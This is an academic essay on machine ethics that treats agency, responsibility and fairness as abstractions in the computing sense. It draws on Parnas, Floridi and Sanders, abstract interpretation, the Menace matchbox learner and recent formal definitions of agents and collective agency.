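# Formalising Agency, Responsibility and Fairness as Abstractions in Machine Ethics

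## What abstraction is in computing, and what it asks of a moral concept

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can act rightly. Researchers want computers to respect moral and social notions, chiefly agency (what makes something the author of an act), responsibility (who answers for an outcome) and fairness (how benefits and burdens fall on different people). A computer can use such a notion only in a form it can process, so researchers write definitions. Each definition consists of variables, a formula over them and a rule for getting a verdict from the result, and anything it leaves out has no effect on the verdict.

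Computing has long relied on abstractions, which are descriptions of a system that keep some of its features and leave out the rest for a stated purpose. The map of the London Underground, for example, keeps the order of the stations but not the distances between them, so it helps passengers plan a train journey but misleads anyone who uses it to judge how far they would have to walk. Abstraction has worked so well for hardware that programmers rely every day on circuits they have never seen and could not explain. Whether it can work as well for moral concepts depends on why it works for circuits.

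### Black boxes, interfaces and the stack

The simplest case is the black box, which its user knows only by what goes in and what comes out. For example, a procedure is a named piece of a program that other programs can call, supplying certain values and getting a result. The interface specifies what the caller must supply and what comes back. Colburn and Shute (2007) point out in *Abstraction in Computer Science* that a programmer can rewrite everything behind the interface without affecting any caller, so long as the interface stays the same.

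The case for designing interfaces to hide things goes back to the computer scientist David Parnas. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he took a small program that reads lines of text, produces every rotation of the words in each line, and lists them all in alphabetical order. He divided it into modules in two ways. The first division followed the flowchart (input, rotate, alphabetise, print), and its modules shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, so only one module depended on how the program stored its lines. He then considered changes that a client might want. Packing the characters into memory differently meant altering every module in the first design but only one in the second. He called the principle behind the second design information hiding. He also acknowledged that his own interface for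 the rotation module broke this principle by fixing the order of the rotations, which no caller needed and which ruled out some good designs.

Engineers build such descriptions in layers. The bottom layer is the flip-flop, a circuit that is always in one of two states. When those states are read as 0 and 1, the flip-flop is a bit. Eight bits make a byte, and some patterns of bits, called machine instructions, stand for operations of the processor. The instruction set is the full list of these instructions, with the effect of each on memory and on the processor's own small stores (its registers). *Granite* (2026), a work on verifying processors, describes the instruction set as the contract between hardware and software. Chip makers may rearrange anything beneath it, provided that every instruction still has its specified effect. Procedures are a higher layer, and above them is the process,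 a running program that its programmer can treat as having the machine to itself, although it shares the processor with many others.

Colburn and Shute distinguish abstraction in computing from abstraction in mathematics. A geometer proving a theorem about triangles neglects their colour because it is irrelevant at every level. Computing instead hides details that still matter, so a programmer who ignores flip-flops depends on them at every instant. Moral definitions need the same distinction. If a definition of blame has no variable for the pressure an agent was under, either pressure is irrelevant to blame or something beneath the definition accounts for it. An engineer can point to the part of a computer that handles a hidden detail, but ethics may have no equivalent.

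### Observables and levels

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders turned the practice of abstraction in computing into a vocabulary for describing anything. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) starts from the typed variable, which is a name together with its type, the set of values it may take. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it stands for. This statement distinguishes observables that share a typed variable. If a researcher in Oxford uses *h* for a person's height in feet and a colleague in Rome uses *h* for height in metres, they share a typed variable but have different observables.

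A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. The observables' types usually permit combinations of values that never occur, so the modeller adds a behaviour, which is a condition that holds for exactly the combinations the system can produce. For example, if four traffic lights at a crossing each have type {red, amber, green}, the types allow all four to be green at once, but the behaviour rules that out.

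A traffic light illustrates most of the method. Describing a light in Rome needs only one observable, *colour*, whose type consists of the values red, amber and green. This description leaves out the lamp's brightness, its height above the road and how long it has been lit. The same type fails in Oxford, where red and amber show together for part of every cycle, because it has no value for an observer to record at that point. The Oxford type needs a fourth value, red-amber.

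Somebody who has to build the light needs more detail, say the wavelength of the lamp. Wavelength belongs to the concrete level and colour to the abstract level, and a relation connects them: *colour* is red exactly when the wavelength lies between two fixed limits, and likewise for the others. Floridi and Sanders then impose a consistency condition. If *p* is the behaviour at the abstract level, *q* the behaviour at the concrete level and *R* the relation between them, then for every concrete state *c*:

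*q*(*c*) implies that there is some abstract state *a* with *R*(*a*, *c*) and *p*(*a*).

Everything the concrete system can do must correspond to something the abstract description allows. A lamp that glowed blue would break this condition.

The choice of observables can also make something orderly look arbitrary. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching chess while seeing only which file each piece is on, files being the columns that run from player to player. A rook that moves along its file seems to stand still, and whether a move captures a piece looks like chance. Seeing the ranks as well restores the ordinary game. Similarly, a formal definition of fairness may match people's judgements in some cases and not in others, with no visible pattern. The judgements may be erratic, or the definition may lack an observable that people are using.

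The method of abstraction does not determine which level is right. A taster and a buyer use different sets of observables for the same wine, and neither set is truer. Floridi and Sanders treat agency the same way, giving three criteria that a thing can meet or fail only relative to a stated level of abstraction.

### Losing detail without being wrong

An abstraction discards information, but it need not mislead. The standard illustration is the rule of signs, which the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta wrote down in the seventh century. Cousot (2019) uses the rule in *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* to introduce abstract interpretation, a way of proving facts about programs by running them on approximations instead of actual values.

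Suppose we know only the signs of two numbers. A positive number times a negative one is always negative, but their sum could be positive, negative or zero, since 5 + (−3) is 2 and 3 + (−5) is −2. A table of sign rules should therefore list the sign of the sum as "unknown", which is less precise than the arithmetic but never false. Machiry's *Galios Connection and Abstract Interpretation* gives the general definition: an abstraction is sound when every claim made at the abstract level holds at the concrete level. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, can still use an abstraction when it gives "unknown". If the position that a program looks up in a list certainly isn't negative, the compiler can omit the check for negative positions. If the sign is unknown, it leaves the check in, and the program runs a little slower.

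Two maps make this exact. The abstraction map, α, takes a set of numbers to the narrowest sign description that covers all of them, so that {1, 3, 5, …} goes to "positive" and {−2, 7} to "not zero". The concretisation map, γ, goes the other way, from a description to all the numbers that it covers. Going out and back turns the odd numbers into all the positive ones: the set has grown, but it still contains everything that it started with. The maps form what mathematicians call a Galois connection when, for every set of numbers *P* and every description *s*,

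α(*P*) is at least as narrow as *s* if and only if *P* lies inside γ(*s*).

Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation* that this guarantees a best description among all the sound descriptions of a set. It also gives a way to calculate the tables. To subtract one sign from another, we take all the numbers that each sign covers, subtract them in every combination, and abstract the result. Negative minus positive gives only negative numbers. Positive minus positive can give any integer, so the result is "unknown".

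Cousot recounts that Michel Sintzoff, an early worker on such analyses, guessed wrong by counting zero as positive while keeping the rule that a positive times a negative is negative. That rule makes 0 × (−1) negative, when it is zero. If a specialist can make a mistake in a domain with two values, definitions of blame call for some caution. In Cousot's other, more instructive example, computers hold integers of limited size, and in Java the most negative integer has no positive counterpart, so the usual method for finding its absolute value returns a negative number. The subtraction table is sound for the integers of mathematics but not for those in the machine. An abstraction is sound only with respect to a particular concrete level, which somebody has to specify.

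More detail can never overturn a sound verdict, so once the analysis has returned "negative", learning the actual numbers will not make the result positive. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a table with "unknown" in every cell is sound but useless.

### Why engineers trust the hardware, and how it leaks

Hardware abstractions meet three conditions.

1. An agreed concrete level exists. Engineers who disagree about what a circuit did can put a probe on it.
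2. The mapping to the abstract level is explicit. This range of voltages counts as 1, that range counts as 0, and the designers wrote it down.
3. Each concrete step has a matching abstract step. When the circuit moves to its next state, the abstract description, moved on by its own rules, arrives at a correct description of that state.

Computer scientists call a relation with this step-by-step matching a simulation, and Floridi and Sanders modelled their consistency condition on it.

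The conditions are less absolute than they look. In *Paths Not Taken*, a tutorial on secure computing, Boebert (2025) says that system designers work with "models all the way down", and quotes Alan Turing's description of a model as "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". Even a circuit diagram is a model of some silicon. So the agreed concrete level is where people stop arguing, and it need not be the lowest level. In Boebert's design, the lower layers get the most testing and analysis, and no part may depend on a part with less assurance than itself.

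*Abstractions*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, makes a more direct challenge by arguing that most fields do very well without agreed criteria for their central concept. Biologists have seven criteria for life, but computing has no consensus on what information is and artificial intelligence has none on intelligence, and people developed the technology anyway. This is true, and it would be a mistake to demand of "fairness" a precision that "information" never had. But engineers build chips out of flip-flops, not information, and nobody disputes what a flip-flop's two states are. A vague concept can inspire a field and organise its departments, but once a lender's program computes fairness and acts on the number, fairness has become a component of the program and has to meet the stricter standard we apply to flip-flops.

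Even good abstractions leak, meaning that something they leave out affects their users anyway. The best-documented example is time. Since the 1960s the industry has counted a processor as correct if it produces the results that the instruction set specifies, however long it takes. That freedom let designers add the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. Reading from the cache takes a fraction of a nanosecond, compared with about a hundred nanoseconds from main memory. Designers also let the processor predict which way a program will branch and start executing that branch early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and registers and memory look as though the branch had never run.

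The cache, however, still holds whatever the discarded instructions fetched. In the Spectre attack, an intruder induces a wrong guess, during which the processor reads a secret and then fetches data from a location that depends on it. The intruder then times a few reads, and the fast one reveals the location and therefore the secret. The processor leaks the secret even though it has done everything the instruction set requires.

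Everything the instruction set specified about registers and memory still held here, but it has no observable for time, so the claim "this program keeps its key secret" cannot be stated in its terms. It is a sound abstraction of what programs compute, but people were relying on it to reason about what programs disclose. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, calls instruction sets ill-suited to secure programming because they leave out the processor's inner details by design, and with them the security consequences.

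The remedy he describes is to add the missing observables. A leakage contract specifies which instruction-level events may influence timing. Under one common policy, these are the path the program takes, the memory addresses it uses, and the inputs to instructions of variable duration, so programmers must keep secrets out of all three. On the hardware side, *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) gives a method for proving that a processor design satisfies its contract. The proof must relate a description of one instruction at a time to a machine that overlaps several. *Granite* cautions that the guarantees are only as sound as the leakage model behind them, and Spectre broke the policy just described. Still, the missing observables can be added, because anyone with a precise enough clock can demonstrate a leak to anyone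 who doubts it.

### The same conditions for a moral concept

A machine can matter morally without using a moral concept. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, an early case for the field, argue that what machines already do has ethical ramifications, and that neglecting them could have serious results. James Moor's much-cited paper *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) sorts ethical machines into four kinds, which his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* explains with examples. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has moral consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns of the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information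 about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit ethical agents, because building them is hard enough to be interesting and may be possible.

In an implicit agent, only the designers need the moral concept, which they use to write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. The cash machine, for example, needs no definition of honesty. An explicit agent needs some such definition because it has to apply the concept to situations its designers did not list. Moor also gives an example of how a poor abstraction affects a machine's moral standing. A program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year works and does some good until the end of 1999. From 2000 it sorts new dates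 before old ones and does harm, although nobody has changed the code, because two digits are no longer enough to put the dates in order.

The three conditions that hold for circuits now become questions about agency, responsibility and fairness.

It is unclear whether moral concepts have an agreed concrete level. If a hospital pump delivers the wrong dose, its log may be a reliable record of settings and keystrokes, but it does not show whether the nurse ought to have noticed. The concrete level could be people's considered judgements, the decisions of courts, or the physical events alone, and a definition of responsibility might pass against one and fail against another. Experiments that compare definitions with what people say use people's judgements as the standard, which works only if people mostly agree with each other.

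Someone has to state explicitly how a person with a history is mapped to a row of values. This is harder for merit or risk than for voltage, because merit and risk are constructs, qualities that people can't observe directly and instead infer from measurements such as test scores or arrests. Two wine tasters who use different types for "colour" have two observables with the same name. Two definitions of fairness can similarly share a name, and their users may argue for years before noticing that they mean different things.

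Of the three requirements, the hardest to satisfy is probably that each concrete step have a matching abstract step, because moral verdicts reverse as details come in. A driver who hits a cyclist seems to be to blame, but perhaps not if the brakes had failed. If the driver had known about the brakes for a week, the driver seems to be to blame again. A sound abstraction never has to take back a verdict, so a definition with no variable for the brakes would have to return "unknown" at the outset rather than "to blame". Some critics conclude that moral concepts cannot be abstracted this way at all, and call the attempt an abstraction error. A defender can reply that the definition needs more variables, as the instruction set did, or that it should return "unknown" more often. Returning "unknown" causes more difficulty in a vehicle than in a compiler. A compiler that cannot determine whether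 a check is needed can leave it in and lose a little speed, but a vehicle still has to steer somewhere when it cannot determine whom it would be wrong to endanger.

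## Formal definitions of agency

A definition of agency has to separate things that act from things that are only acted upon. Most people can tell without a definition that a surgeon is an agent and a landslide is not, but thermostats, learning programs, companies and teams of software are harder to classify. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen formal definitions since 2004. These definitions classify the harder cases differently, and under nearly all of them the result depends on how someone chooses to describe the system.

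### States, transitions and three criteria

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004), the much-cited starting point, treats anything that changes as a transition system, which is a set of states and the transitions between them. A state is the list of the observables' values at one moment. A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and otherwise internal. Input and output are observables too, so whether a transition is external depends on the level of abstraction, the set of observables we have chosen. For example, if we record a car's speed but not the position of its accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself.

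On the loosest notion, an agent is whatever starts something or has an effect, and a patient is whatever receives the effect. Floridi and Sanders reject this notion because it makes an earthquake an agent. They add three criteria, which a system has to meet at a stated level:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change state without responding directly to an interaction, so it has at least two states and some internal transitions.
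- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from state to state.

Autonomy has a much weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, since a clock counts as autonomous. Whether something meets the criteria also depends on the level of abstraction. A rock filmed for thirty seconds meets none of them, but over centuries we would see the weather wear it down, and it would count as interactive.

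### The matchbox machine

The difference between changing state and changing rules is hard to define, and Floridi and Sanders explain it with a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, consists of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the bead it played from each box used in the game. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Losing moves gradually run out of beads, and after enough games Menace never loses.

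Whether Menace meets the criteria depends on what we watch.

| What we observe | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game, with the boxes hidden | yes | yes | no |
| Many games, with the boxes hidden | yes | yes | yes |
| Many games, with the boxes and the manual in view | yes | yes | no |

We cannot detect Menace's learning from a single game. Over many games its results improve, and ordinary statistics show that its way of choosing moves is changing. When we can also see into the boxes, we find that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead at random from the box for the current position. Only the beads change, and at this level they are part of the state. Menace is therefore an agent only at the middle level, where we observe many games but cannot see into the boxes.

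If an abstraction is sound, adding detail never overturns a conclusion drawn from it. Here, adding detail first makes Menace count as an agent and then makes it stop counting as one, so "Menace is adaptable" is not a sound claim about Menace. It becomes sound if we add "as seen by somebody who watches many games and can't see the boxes", but it is then partly a claim about the observer.

Floridi and Sanders accept this, and think the middle level is right for most modern software because its users cannot read the code. This has the awkward consequence that a company could end its product's agency by publishing the source code, without changing what the product does.

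### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of morally qualifiable actions, which are actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, looking after a hospital patient. Both take in information, make their own decisions and revise their procedures as they learn. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software, but an observer at this level of abstraction cannot tell which is which, so if one is a moral agent, the other must be too.

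They then define good and evil for such agents. A threshold function *f* takes the current values of all the observables and returns a single value, and people choose a tolerance *t*. The agent is morally good if

*f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *t*

at all times, and morally evil if some action breaks the limit. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, *f* could be the distance between their actual and their desired well-being. For an email filter it could be the percentage of messages that the filter puts in the wrong place. Even Menace can have a threshold: if a company sells it as the opponent in a computer game, it behaves unethically when it still loses after an agreed number of practice games.

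The formula is exact, but all the moral judgement lies in choosing *f* and *t*, and the method includes no guidance on how to choose them. A computer game that is too easy to beat is a poor product, but it doesn't seem to have done anything morally wrong. The email filter example has a different problem. Suppose two filters each misplace one message in a hundred, but one loses advertisements and the other loses every letter from the user's hospital. They get the same score because *f* has no observable for the subject of a message.

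A broader objection is that no level of abstraction is natural, and that this one is too simple and artificial to capture morality. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they never needed a natural level, because we can rank levels for a given purpose by how much they explain and how well they fit the data. That seems right, and the threshold is a good tool for supervising a thermostat. But the threshold is just a specification. Engineers already had specifications, and calling a system "morally good" when it meets one adds nothing they could check.

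### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders answer three objections to the idea of a moral agent without a mind. The first is that software has no goals, but they can add goals to the observables and much software will still qualify. The second is that software has no intentions. They reply that nobody has direct access to anyone's intentions, so a test that relies on them is hard to apply even to people. The third is that software has no freedom, to which they reply that it could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and that this is all we ask in practice.

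They take the objection about responsibility more seriously, and concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. They respond by separating accountability from responsibility, which usually go together. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally qualifiable. To be responsible as well, it needs the right intentional states, so that praise or blame makes sense. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, since he had done all he could to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog can likewise be accountable for a good outcome without being responsible for it, since to the dog the search is a game. Where we would punish a person, we can modify a faulty program, disconnect it or delete it without a backup.

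*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) argues that this must not relieve the designer of responsibility. The paper uses the labels LoA1 and LoA2 for different levels of abstraction than Floridi and Sanders do. For Floridi and Sanders, LoA1 is the loose notion of agency that includes earthquakes, and LoA2 adds the three criteria. For Grodzinsky and colleagues, LoA1 is the user's view of a program and LoA2 is the designer's.

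The designer can see the table that controls what the program does. If nothing can modify the table, the program is plainly different from a human being in the designer's view. It is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider a program that can rewrite its table completely and has machine counterparts of learning and intention. This program may meet every condition that Floridi and Sanders set, but the designer retains strong moral responsibility. Menace falls between these cases because its beads are a table that changes with every game, but Michie's instructions for adding and removing them do not change.

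One possible reply is that a sufficiently detailed view of a human brain might also reveal a table of fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could ever model a person that way. If it could, the designer's view would rule out human agency as well as the machine's. The reply shows that having fixed rules is a poor reason to deny that something is an agent. It does not answer the point about designers, because people have no designer who chose their learning rule.

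Floridi and Sanders disagree with Grodzinsky and colleagues less than it appears, since Floridi and Sanders never assigned responsibility to the machine. They differ over whether we must keep looking for a responsible person after an accident. In his later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi counts it as an advantage that we can stop looking for a responsible individual whenever something evil happens, because the source may not be a person. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that we must keep looking until we reach the designer.

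In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues (2020) argue that the category of moral agents that are accountable but not responsible is empty. Their example is a recruitment program that rates job applicants and gives women lower scores. Floridi and Sanders's definition makes the program a moral agent of this kind, but Fritz and colleagues question what we gain by calling it one. Avalanches, chainsaws and falling roof tiles also do harm, and nobody calls them moral agents. The company can reprogram or scrap the software whatever we call it. Treating the program as the accountable party also gives the people who built or bought it an excuse.

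The avalanche is not a fair comparison, since it fails the three criteria just as the earthquake does. The rest of the criticism is harder to answer, and one of Floridi's own comparisons supports it. He compares re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks for a river, and writes that neither is a punishment. But a river isn't an agent, so we evidently don't need the concept of agency to justify re-engineering things.

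Adaptability may still be a useful idea in practice. If a system's behaviour changes with experience, we cannot rely on a past test to predict how it will behave later, so someone has to keep monitoring it. That is a good reason to distinguish adaptive systems from others, but not to call them moral.

Fritz and colleagues are less critical of the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who distinguishes the causal agency of things, the intentional agency of people, and the "triadic agency" of user, designer and artefact together. In her scheme, only people bear responsibility, but we have to examine the artefact to work out how much each person bears. They still object that she uses the word "agency" for all three.

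### Agents as explanations

Later definitions leave out moral terms and specify only when it is correct, or at least useful, to say that a system pursues a goal.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two explanations of the same behaviour against each other. If the system is a device, it responds to each input according to a rule. If it is an agent, it chooses whatever serves some goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe the method as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which reasons backwards from what a system does to the goals that would account for it. In outline the comparison is an application of Bayes's rule:

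P(agent | behaviour) = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*D*)

Here *p* is our prior probability that the system is an agent, *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and *D* is the probability of that behaviour if it is a device.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner reaches its charger from many different corners of a house. "It is trying to get to the charger" covers every route, while a list of responses needs a separate entry for each. Suppose also that the probability of this behaviour is *A* = 0.05 if the cleaner is an agent and *D* = 0.001 if it is following a list of responses. Someone who started with even odds would then be 98 per cent sure that the cleaner is an agent, while someone who started at 1 per cent would be about 34 per cent sure. More evidence would bring the two closer together, but the conclusion still depends on the prior and on which goals and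 rules were included in the comparison, as well as on the cleaner's behaviour.

### Agents as things that would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. This gives a test for agency, rather than asking what best explains a system's behaviour. The test uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Each variable is paired with a mechanism, the rule that sets its value. We change the mechanism that leads from an action to its outcome, leave everything else alone, and check whether the mechanism that selects the action changes in response. If it does, we have identified a decision and an outcome it serves.

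If an agent is defined as a system that adapts when its actions have different effects, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. It turns the heating on when a room gets cold. If its wires were crossed so that "on" ran the air conditioning, it would still switch on in a cold room and make the room colder. An engineer would notice and rewire it. If the model includes the engineer, the thermostat's rule does respond to what its actions achieve, so the thermostat and engineer together meet this definition.

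Menace does rather well on this test. If the players agree that three in a row now loses, the operator removes beads from the boxes that led to completed lines, and Menace gradually learns to avoid completing lines. It would therefore have played differently if its moves had had different effects, and this remains true after an observer looks into the boxes. The test improves on the three criteria because an observer cannot destroy Menace's agency just by learning how it works. However, the model has to include the training, because a model of a single game with fixed beads contains nothing that could adapt.

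So the answer still depends on which variables the modeller chose, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four properties that a standard account in philosophy and cognitive science requires of an agent, and argue that we can judge each only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments.

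To define an agent, we must first draw a boundary between it and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program, we can likewise draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, and the program's best policy can depend on which we choose.

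An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' point about variables.

An agent must have a goal, but anything can be described as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such empty goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

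Finally, an agent must adapt. As with the matchboxes, whether a program adapts depends on how we look at it. A program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts if we count any change in output, but not if we look at the fixed rule that produces it.

Abel and colleagues claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, which is more than they show. Two plausible frames can give different answers without being equally good. Abel and colleagues themselves mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we treat something as an agent when it is useful to do so. They do not formally define a frame or prove their thesis, and they say that both remain to be done.

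Abel and colleagues define agency relative to a frame of reference, but they give no equations for converting a description in one frame into a description in another. Physicists have such equations for motion. If a passenger is at rest relative to a train, and the train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, they can calculate that the passenger is also moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform.

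### When a group is an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues provide something close to that for one kind of change in level, from a group's members to the group as a whole. People readily say that a country wants something or that a company has a strategy. The question is when such a description faithfully simplifies what the members are doing.

They start with a single agent. A decision rule counts as an agent for a given utility (a score for outcomes) if it maximises the expected score in every situation the rest of the model might present. Their framework allows other notions of rationality, but this is the main one. This definition alone is too broad, because if every outcome has the same score, every rule maximises it and counts as an agent. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its decision rule differs between at least two situations.

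Next they connect two models, a detailed one with the members and a simple one with the group. One map, τ, translates values from the detailed model to the simple one, and another, ω, translates interventions. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

τ(what happens in the detailed model after *y*) has the same distribution as (what happens in the simple model after ω(*y*)).

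We get the same answer whether we intervene on the members and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention and apply it to the group. This resembles the step-by-step matching that makes circuits trustworthy, but applied to causes.

Because the relation is exact, Jørgensen and colleagues can prove theorems about it, one of which limits where agency can appear. It assumes that the members' rules are fixed, meaning they don't respond to changes elsewhere in the model. It also assumes that the translation keeps all the inputs to the group's decision distinct, and that every intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one. Under these conditions, the group's decision cannot be a non-trivial agent. Leaving things out therefore does not create an agent, although hiding Menace's boxes was enough to make it adaptable on the earlier definition. Any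 responsiveness in the group has to come from responsiveness in the members.

Jørgensen and colleagues take their first example from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. An actor-critic system has a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is to predict accurately, and neither part's objective is the reward itself. If we apply the standard single-agent test to each part separately, neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world that produces the reward, but the whole system seems to have one. The authors prove that a model with one agent maximising the true reward is a valid abstraction of the two-part system.

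The other example is a simulation of five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. Each citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the home country's pollution and *Q* is the world total, so citizens benefit from pollution at home up to a point and are harmed by the total. Jørgensen and colleagues change some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and work out how everyone then votes. They try to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as a single agent with its own utility.

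How well this works depends on the voting system. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the model's error is 95.0 per cent lower than that of a baseline that predicts no change. Under median voting, it is 88.6 per cent lower. When a random citizen decides for the whole country, the model does 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline.

It is reasonable to conclude that the first two systems turn a population into an agent, at least in this simulation, where the country's utility has the same form as the citizens'. Whether the third system fails to do so is less certain. A random choice of citizen is hard to predict on any theory, and the system's poor score may reflect the difficulty of learning the translation.

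### A process runs a program, an agent pursues a goal

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, comes at the subject from engineering. He proposes to add the agent to the standard abstractions of computing, beside the procedure and the process. His slogan is that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent on his working definition has four parts, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*):

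- *G* is a goal, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is a policy generator, which works out what to do while the system is running.
- *M* is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next.
- *E* is an interface to the environment, with the actions available and the observations that can come back.

Foster's definition depends mostly on Π. Plenty of older software runs for years without supervision. A Kubernetes operator, for example, keeps a cluster of computers in a desired condition, but it follows corrective steps that a developer wrote, so Foster excludes it. He also excludes a language model without memory because it has no goal that persists between exchanges. He describes a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to systems that compose new courses of action with tools nobody fully described to them. Menace would rank low on this continuum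 because its boxes list every position it can meet.

Unlike the others, this definition changes what an engineer has to verify. An engineer can inspect a fixed policy before switching it on, but can't inspect a plan that doesn't exist yet. The engineer must instead verify the generator by proving that every state reachable under any plan it might produce is safe. Foster thinks this may be intractable for open-ended systems. He recommends enforcing the important limits outside the generator with a small trusted mechanism, such as a spending governor or a sandbox, that blocks forbidden actions whatever the generator proposes.

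Foster sets accountability aside as a subject that needs its own treatment, but returns to it when he considers how agents combine. Processes combine by exchanging messages, while agents combine by delegating. An agent that delegates part of its task has to pass on its budget, its constraints and some of its authority. Authority differs from ability, since a program that can delete a database may have no permission to do so. Foster adds accountability to the list of what delegation must preserve and asks who is responsible when the delegate misbehaves, but leaves the question open. He calls the rules for delegation the central unsolved problem of composing agents. If so, accountability is one of the details that this abstraction will fail to hide, and engineers will have to put it back in before agents compose as reliably as processes do.

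### Is relativity a defect?

None of these definitions makes agency a plain fact about a system, but this seems harmless for prediction. If treating a country as one agent predicts its pollution and treating it as 200 voters takes too long, we use the simpler description and check its predictions against the results. Jørgensen and colleagues have shown that we can state the relation between the two descriptions exactly. How to choose the bottom level remains an open question. Engineers agree on a thermostat's voltages, but nobody has a rule for which variables belong in its causal model, or for whether its designer is one of them.

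If the verdict on who must answer for a harm depends on the level of abstraction, the parties have an interest in choosing the level. A vendor whose software has injured somebody would like the court to see an adaptive system that acted independently, while the injured person would like it to see the designer's table. Floridi is right that stating the level permits a fair comparison between analyses, but a party can still state a level that serves its own interests. Agency relative to a level can therefore support judgements of accountability only if somebody other than the parties fixes the level, preferably before the accident.

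### From agency to moral agency

The definitions since 2018 contain no moral variable. A chess program could satisfy several of them even if none of its moves raised a moral question. Floridi and Sanders's extra condition, the capacity to cause good or evil, doesn't add much because it depends on what a system is connected to. If the same chess program's moves controlled a hospital ventilator, it would become a moral agent without any change to the program itself.

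In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) start from James Moor's distinction between machines with ethics built into the design (implicit) and machines that work out for themselves what is right (explicit). Moor would tell them apart by their internal reasoning. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want a test that an outside observer could apply, because the inner workings of such machines are often too opaque to inspect. They look for the difference in how a machine sorts its options.

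Of the actions open to a machine at a given moment, let *P* be those we would permit given our ethical expectations, *Q* those the machine classifies as permissible, and *C* those that would count as malfunctions given what the manufacturer has promised. No action is in both *P* and *C*. We also regard some actions as ethically equivalent, and the machine classifies some as equivalent too.

A machine is implicitly ethical if every action in *Q* is also in *P*, we consider all the actions in *Q* ethically equivalent, and every action outside *Q* is a malfunction. A toaster is an example, because if it electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned rather than made a bad choice.

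A machine is explicitly ethical if it sorts actions in a way consistent with ours and at least one action is wrong without being a malfunction. Consistency means that whenever the machine permits an action, it permits every action we consider equivalent, and whenever it treats two actions as equivalent, we permit both or neither.

No machine can be both implicitly and explicitly ethical. Suppose one of the machine's actions is wrong but not a malfunction. If the machine were implicitly ethical, every action outside *Q* would be a malfunction, so this action would be in *Q*. But everything in *Q* is also in *P*, so we would permit the action, which contradicts its being wrong. A machine can therefore be explicitly ethical only if it is able to do wrong.

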